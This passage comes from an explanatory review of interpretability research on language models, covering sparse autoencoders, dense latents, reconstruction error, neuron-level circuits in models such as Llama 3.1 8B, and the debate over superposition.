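Some coordinates also stand out in the model's weights. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each attention matrix reads from or writes to each coordinate, and flagged coordinates more than four standard deviations above the average.

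In Llama 2 7B, coordinate 2533, which carries massive activations, was flagged in the attention query matrix of all 32 layers. Coordinate 1512, which does not carry them, was flagged in the attention output matrix of all 32 layers. In Llama 3 8B, 164 of the 4,096 coordinates were flagged in the same type of matrix in at least three layers.

Dewage and colleagues suggest that these coordinates are channels through which layers communicate. Their experiments don't test this, because they removed large weights or large components of whole matrices, not the flagged coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* reports that the learned weights in normalisation tend to be smaller for large coordinates, so large reading weights may also partly compensate for those smaller weights.

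### The direction of the next prediction

Coordinate size is one way to single out part of the stream. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* instead uses as its reference point the output matrix's row for the token the model is about to predict. This "prediction direction" changes with the prediction and generally involves many coordinates.

In 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, Guda removed each vector's component along this direction. Guda then took the few directions along which the remaining vectors differed most between prompts, and the next few as a second group. On questions with one-word answers, these directions and the prediction direction together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, however wide the model was. This number is small partly because the method allows at most 12 directions in each group.

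Experiments that changed the vectors are more informative. Disturbing the first group altered the model's output immediately and often changed its approach to the task, while disturbing the second group altered the output only several tokens later. The thousands of remaining dimensions varied much less from prompt to prompt, but the models still depended on them at every step. The prediction direction was nearly perpendicular to the directions of greatest variance, so an analysis that keeps only the largest principal components could miss much of what determines the next word.

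## Splitting the vector into readable directions

A coordinate mixes many features, and a probe finds only the direction a researcher trained it to find. To list everything an activation vector contains, researchers need a full set of units that are easier to read than coordinates. They can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find a large dictionary of directions, or they can use the model's own MLP neurons, each of which already adds one fixed vector to the residual stream.

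### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a long list *f*, with one number for each latent in the dictionary. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant vector. The ReLU keeps every latent at zero or above. Training minimises:

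loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises activity, with λ setting the balance between them. Without the second term, the autoencoder could use thousands of latents for every token, which would be no easier to read than the original vector. Researchers usually keep each direction at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions.

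A stream with two coordinates and three features is enough to show the method and its main weakness. Suppose the three directions lie 120 degrees apart, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder:

- animate: (1, 0)
- plural: (−0.5, 0.87)
- past tense: (−0.5, −0.87)

| Features present, each with strength 2 | Vector | Latents (animate, plural, past) | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
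| Animate | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| Plural | (−1, 1.73) | 0, 2, 0 | (−1, 1.73) |
| Animate and plural | (1, 1.73) | 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) |

The autoencoder recovers a single feature exactly, even though there are more features than coordinates. When two features are present, the right latents are active, but at half the correct strength. Doubling the encoder's weights would correct the third row but make the first two wrong. We should therefore expect some error even from an autoencoder that has learned all the right directions.

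### A dictionary for 4,096 coordinates

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 autoencoders of two sizes, trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders cover the residual stream after each of the 32 layers and what the attention and MLP parts add to it.

| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Latents per coordinate | 8 | 32 |
| Weights in the encoder and decoder | 268 million | 1.07 billion |
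| Latents active per token | About 50 | About 50 |

During training, these autoencoders keep the 50 most active latents for each token and set the rest to zero, rather than penalising activity. After training, the researchers replaced this rule with a fixed threshold that leaves 50 latents active on average, so a latent no longer switches off just because others are stronger. Keeping the top 50 instead of using a penalty cut the number of active latents from about 150 to 50 with no loss of accuracy.

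A token's 4,096 numbers thus become about 50 non-zero ones. To test whether those 50 are readable, the researchers sampled 768 latents from three layers. They gave GPT-4o the 20 passages in which each latent was most active and had it describe the latent and rate how consistent the passages were. About 10% of the latents showed no pattern. Some of the other 90% showed only a broad theme, which was enough to score above the minimum. The ratings also don't cover a latent's weaker activations, which may follow a different pattern.

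The size of the dictionary affects which concepts get a latent. At layer 15, the wide autoencoder has a latent for Brexit, while the closest latent in the smaller ones responds to historical movements in general. Latents for related concepts point in similar directions. In a group of 36 latents for wars, pandemics and other disasters, drawn from three autoencoders, even the least similar pair had a cosine of 0.28. By comparison, the most similar pair in a set of random directions as large as the wide dictionary had a cosine of about 0.10.

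### Latents that are active much of the time

The method assumes that each feature is absent from most tokens, yet autoencoders regularly learn some latents that are active on 10% to 50% of them. The *Llama Scope* team tried to keep such latents below 2% of the total, on the grounds that they are likely to be uninterpretable. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are a side effect of training. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, which has a width of 2,304, and called a latent dense if it was active on more than 10% of tokens. Their test had four steps:

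1. Take an autoencoder trained on the last layer's vectors and find its dense latents.
2. Remove from every vector the part that lies in the space spanned by those latents' directions.
3. Train a new autoencoder on what is left.
4. For comparison, repeat steps 2 and 3 with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The autoencoder from step 3 learned far fewer dense latents, while the one from step 4 learned about as many as before. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents. This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the stream. It is weaker evidence about any individual latent because, as the researchers acknowledge, an autoencoder could span the right space with the wrong set of directions.

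Dense latents tend to come in opposite pairs. A latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them for a property that varies in both directions. If a vector's projection on some direction is +3, one latent is 3 and its partner is 0, and if the projection is −3, the values are reversed. Sun and colleagues scored each latent *i* by comparing its encoder and decoder weights with those of every other latent *j*:

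score = highest value, over all j, of cos(encᵢ, encⱼ) × cos(decᵢ, decⱼ)

If both cosines are −0.95, the score is 0.90. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Two near-copies of one latent would also score high, but the researchers found none.

They then sorted the dense latents by what they respond to. Five of the classes have a fairly clear function:

| Class | What the latents track | Where they appear |
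|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text throughout |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" and "in" | Early layers |
| Context-binding | Which of a passage's main ideas is current | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | How confident the next prediction is | Last layers |
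| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |

A sixth class, a pair of latents that mostly rebuilds the direction of greatest variance, has no obvious meaning.

The meaningful-word latents are related to part of speech. The researchers tried to predict whether a latent would be active from a word's part of speech. Individual categories such as "verb" predicted activity poorly for most latents, but grouping all content words together gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers. The early layers therefore seem to have a direction that distinguishes content words from function words, although an AUC of 0.8 leaves much of the latents' activity unexplained.

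Context-binding latents seem to change meaning from one passage to another. In one passage, one latent of a pair marked facts about casinos and the other marked the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same pair marked healthcare and a press conference. When the researchers steered Gemma towards one latent of a pair, its continuation often moved to the idea that latent had marked in the same passage. A language model judged which latent each continuation matched. It was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases for the most effective pairs when given examples from the same passage, but in 53% to 80% when given examples from other passages. The experiment can't rule out that the latents instead encode some general property that is hard to put into words.

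Nullspace latents lie along directions that the output matrix maps almost to zero. Adding to the vector along these directions can still affect the prediction, because it lengthens the vector and normalisation then shrinks the other components. Removing one pair of these latents concentrated the predicted probabilities on fewer tokens, but the effect was much smaller when the normalisation factor was held fixed. Nullspace latents make up 40% of the dense latents in the last layer, and alphabet latents another 20%.

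The directions of dense latents change with depth. In "Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs", Sun and colleagues compared the spaces spanned by each layer's densest latents. Layers 0 to 4 largely share one space and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. Across the whole model, they could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim better for dense latents as a group than for each one.

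### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers measure how much an autoencoder's errors worsen a model's predictions by running the model with x̂ in place of *x* at one layer. With the wide *Llama Scope* autoencoder at layer 15, the loss of Llama 3.1 8B rose by 0.162, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability about 15% lower on average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports smaller increases in loss for newer autoencoders. It also tests a bypass, which restores the vectors' first principal component separately instead of using the autoencoder to reconstruct it.

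| Model | Rise in loss | Rise with the bypass | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.080 | 0.078 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 | 44% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 | 11% |

The large gain in Qwen is consistent with a few enormous values dominating the squared error, so that training neglects everything else. But these values can't be the main source of error in general, because the bypass removed only a ninth of the error in Pythia 6.9B, where nearly all the variance in the middle layer also lies along one direction.

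Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that a rise of 0.1, which may sound small, should be converted into the training compute needed to undo it, because a model that already predicts well needs much more compute for a small further gain. By that measure, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time reduced a model to about the performance of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Nanda agreed in a reply but noted that the right conversion curve is hard to find. The estimate also covers only one layer, but an analysis that follows features through the model has to insert autoencoders at several.

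Measures of reconstruction accuracy are a poor guide to this cost. The *Llama Scope* team used the formula

explained variance = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

which does not subtract the average vector first. If half of the squared length came from a component shared by all tokens, an autoencoder could score 0.5 by always returning that component, without distinguishing one word from another. *ReSAE* (2026) shows the mismatch in practice. Its method removes the part of each layer's vector that is linearly predictable from an earlier layer and trains the autoencoder on the rest. In Pythia-1.4B, this lowered the explained variance but preserved the model's predictions better when autoencoders replaced several layers at once.

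Some of the reconstruction error comes from using one dictionary for every kind of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with autoencoders trained only on clinical text. The clinical autoencoders had a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable from the original vector. The general autoencoders had missed linear structure that a dictionary could in principle have captured. The clinical autoencoders' remaining error was mostly non-linear, and adding more latents of the same kind may not fix it.

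*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that texts unlike the usual data needed more active latents and often left a larger reconstruction error. It covers several models, including Llama 3.1 8B with a dictionary of 65,536 latents at layer 19. Text length has a milder effect. On documents eight times as long as their training texts, the *Llama Scope* autoencoders had an error that levelled off at about 12% above normal.

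### Features that need more than one direction

Even a perfect reconstruction can split a feature in an unhelpful way. Language models can represent the days of the week as a ring, as Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, notes from earlier research. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, each has two coordinates:

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
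|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

The first coordinate doesn't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, and no single direction preserves the order of the days around the whole circle. A sparse autoencoder could learn seven latents, one for each day. It would then rebuild the vectors well, but the order of the days, such as Tuesday following Monday, would appear only in the angles between the latents' directions. The twelve months form a similar circle in the small network trained on Wikipedia word statistics.

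A ring can still be read using two directions, so it is only a mild exception to the idea that each direction has one meaning. Hewitt's own experiments challenge that idea more strongly. Hewitt trained a single steering vector that made a language model perform four different tasks, depending only on how strongly it was applied, and two other vectors that each steered well for one task but whose sum steered for an unrelated third. If steering were linear, applying a vector more strongly would produce more of the same effect, and adding two vectors would combine their effects. Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so they are better evidence about how a model can respond to artificial changes than about how it encodes ordinary words.

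Another problem, called absorption, can occur when one feature includes another. Suppose the direction for "dog" already includes some of the "animate" direction. The autoencoder can then rebuild the vector with the "dog" latent alone, and activating the "animate" latent too would only add to the penalty. The "animate" latent may therefore stay at zero for "dog", even though a probe would find a high projection on the "animate" direction. This makes an inactive latent weak evidence that a feature is absent.

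### Going back to neurons

MLP neurons have no reconstruction error because they are part of the model, but interpretability researchers had largely set them aside. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural unit of a network for computation, but not for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that study of a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

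Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons used the wrong numbers. Inside an MLP, the neurons' activations come first, and a matrix then turns them into the vector that the MLP adds to the stream:

m = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_n w_n

Here *a* is a neuron's activation and *w* is the fixed vector the neuron writes. Earlier studies had compared sparse autoencoders with the coordinates of *m*, not with the neurons' activations.

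The researchers tested both on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". They ranked the units by estimated effect on this preference and kept the top ones as a circuit. As in the animacy study, a circuit should be faithful, which here means that the model keeps its preference when every unit outside the circuit is set to its average value. It should also be complete, meaning that the preference disappears when every unit inside the circuit is set to its average instead.

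Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of the MLP output's coordinates. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. That matched the *Llama Scope* autoencoders trained on the MLP output. The better ranking method also improved the circuits made of coordinates, so the factor of 100 partly depends on the older method. Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters gave similar results.

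Plurality also takes a route through these neurons similar to the one it takes in Pythia-70M. At the noun and the word after it, the most important neurons were mostly in the middle layers, and several responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. One in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were in late layers and tracked the form of the upcoming verb. Some of the important neurons were hard to read. The automatic description of one listed only the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can") for one sign of its activation and vague references to objects or concepts for the other.

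In a second task, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer in the expected way. The hand selection makes this circuit look tidier than the full set of 257. The team also left out 12 neurons that were active in every dataset and at many positions, so a minority of neurons are dense too.

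### Reading a neuron by what it writes

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have the same effect each time. Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the stream, because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron did not mention John.

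Shone and Dunlap therefore judged neurons by their output vectors, which they read with the Jacobian lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a newer version of the lens that finds intermediate concepts more reliably. Shone and Dunlap used their readings to arrive at a figure of about 1% or less for cases in which a neuron writes two unrelated concepts at once. The lens tends to miss grammatical content, so the figure is better evidence about concepts with names than about features such as "past tense".

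They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This suggests that the stream's directions are fairly stable for this kind of content. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the spaces that dense latents occupy change between the early, middle and late layers. Both findings can be true because they concern different models and dense latents are a small part of any dictionary.

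In Shone and Dunlap's tests on safety tasks, the neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained steering vectors when used for steering.

Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP is divided into many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero for every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

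- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** activations predicted from the description undid 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
- **Writing:** the descriptions were good enough to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

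Detection is the easiest of these tests, because random text rarely resembles what a neuron responds to. The simulation result is more convincing, but it covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues argue that strong activations are the ones that matter, since most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

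### A smaller share but a larger number

The 92.2% figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It let each model's loss rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about 20 times as many per token. The same happened in every family of dense models, which use the whole MLP for each token.

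| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These counts are totals across all layers. They are far above the 200 neurons that sufficed for subject–verb agreement because this test requires preserving the whole prediction, not just the choice between two verb forms.

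The group also questions how typical the mixture-of-experts result is. Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is active for every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. The group has not checked this for the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself.

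The study measures how many neurons a prediction depends on, not how many concepts each neuron represents. Despite its title, it is therefore compatible with the claim that most neurons have one function, since a model could use 286,000 neurons for one token, each with a single narrow function. The group plans a separate study of Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

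### Why clean neurons don't make clean coordinates

The three directions in the first toy example can also serve as the output vectors of three neurons, each with exactly one job. For "dogs", suppose the neurons have activations of 6, 3 and 3:

| Neuron | Activation | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animate | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Plural | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Noun | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
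| Sum | | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The sum is the vector for "dogs" from that example. Each neuron responds to only one feature, but it changes all three coordinates, and a reader can't tell from any one coordinate's value which neurons produced it.

The mixing is much worse at full size. Suppose that a quarter of the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B matter for a token, and that each adds a vector of length one in a random direction. Each of these 3,584 neurons then changes a given coordinate by about 1/64, while their combined effect on it is typically about 0.94, or 60 times as much. The best direct evidence for this explanation comes from Arora and colleagues, who found circuits about 100 times smaller when they used the activations instead of the coordinates of *m*, although both describe the same addition to the stream. The rotation test, in which the stream's own axes were only slightly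 more informative than random ones, also supports this explanation.

### The dispute over superposition

Cammarata concludes more broadly from the neuron results that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to do several things. The best-known evidence for superposition was a circuit in an image model that Cammarata and Chris Olah described in 2020. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

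According to Cammarata, neurons with several functions usually started with one and grew outwards from it. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 7% of neuron poles have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata notes that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included. The growth explanation is hard to disprove if any chain of associations counts as growth, but researchers can test it by following neurons through training.

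Linsefors agrees about neurons but disagrees about the residual stream. If superposition were everywhere, she argues, interference would build up and the model would have to use too much of its capacity to correct errors. She also cites a result from splitting a model's weights into separate components, in which the MLPs had fewer active components than neurons. Her argument applies only to models near full capacity, because a model with spare capacity doesn't need compression anywhere.

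Counting supports her distinction. At most 4,096 of the 14,336 output vectors in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B can be perpendicular to one another, so if every neuron had a separate job, the directions they write would have to overlap in the stream. Clean neurons are therefore not evidence against superposition in the stream. A layer made up entirely of clean neurons would require it, unless many of their jobs are combinations of a smaller number of features.

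Neurons also cover only part of what the stream contains. When attention copies "plural" from a noun to a later word, it adds the information without using an MLP neuron at that word. A list of active neurons would include contributions that later layers have cancelled. A sparse autoencoder trained on the stream takes the current vector as its input, including whatever attention has added, and reduces it to about 50 latents. It leaves out the part of the vector that it can't rebuild.
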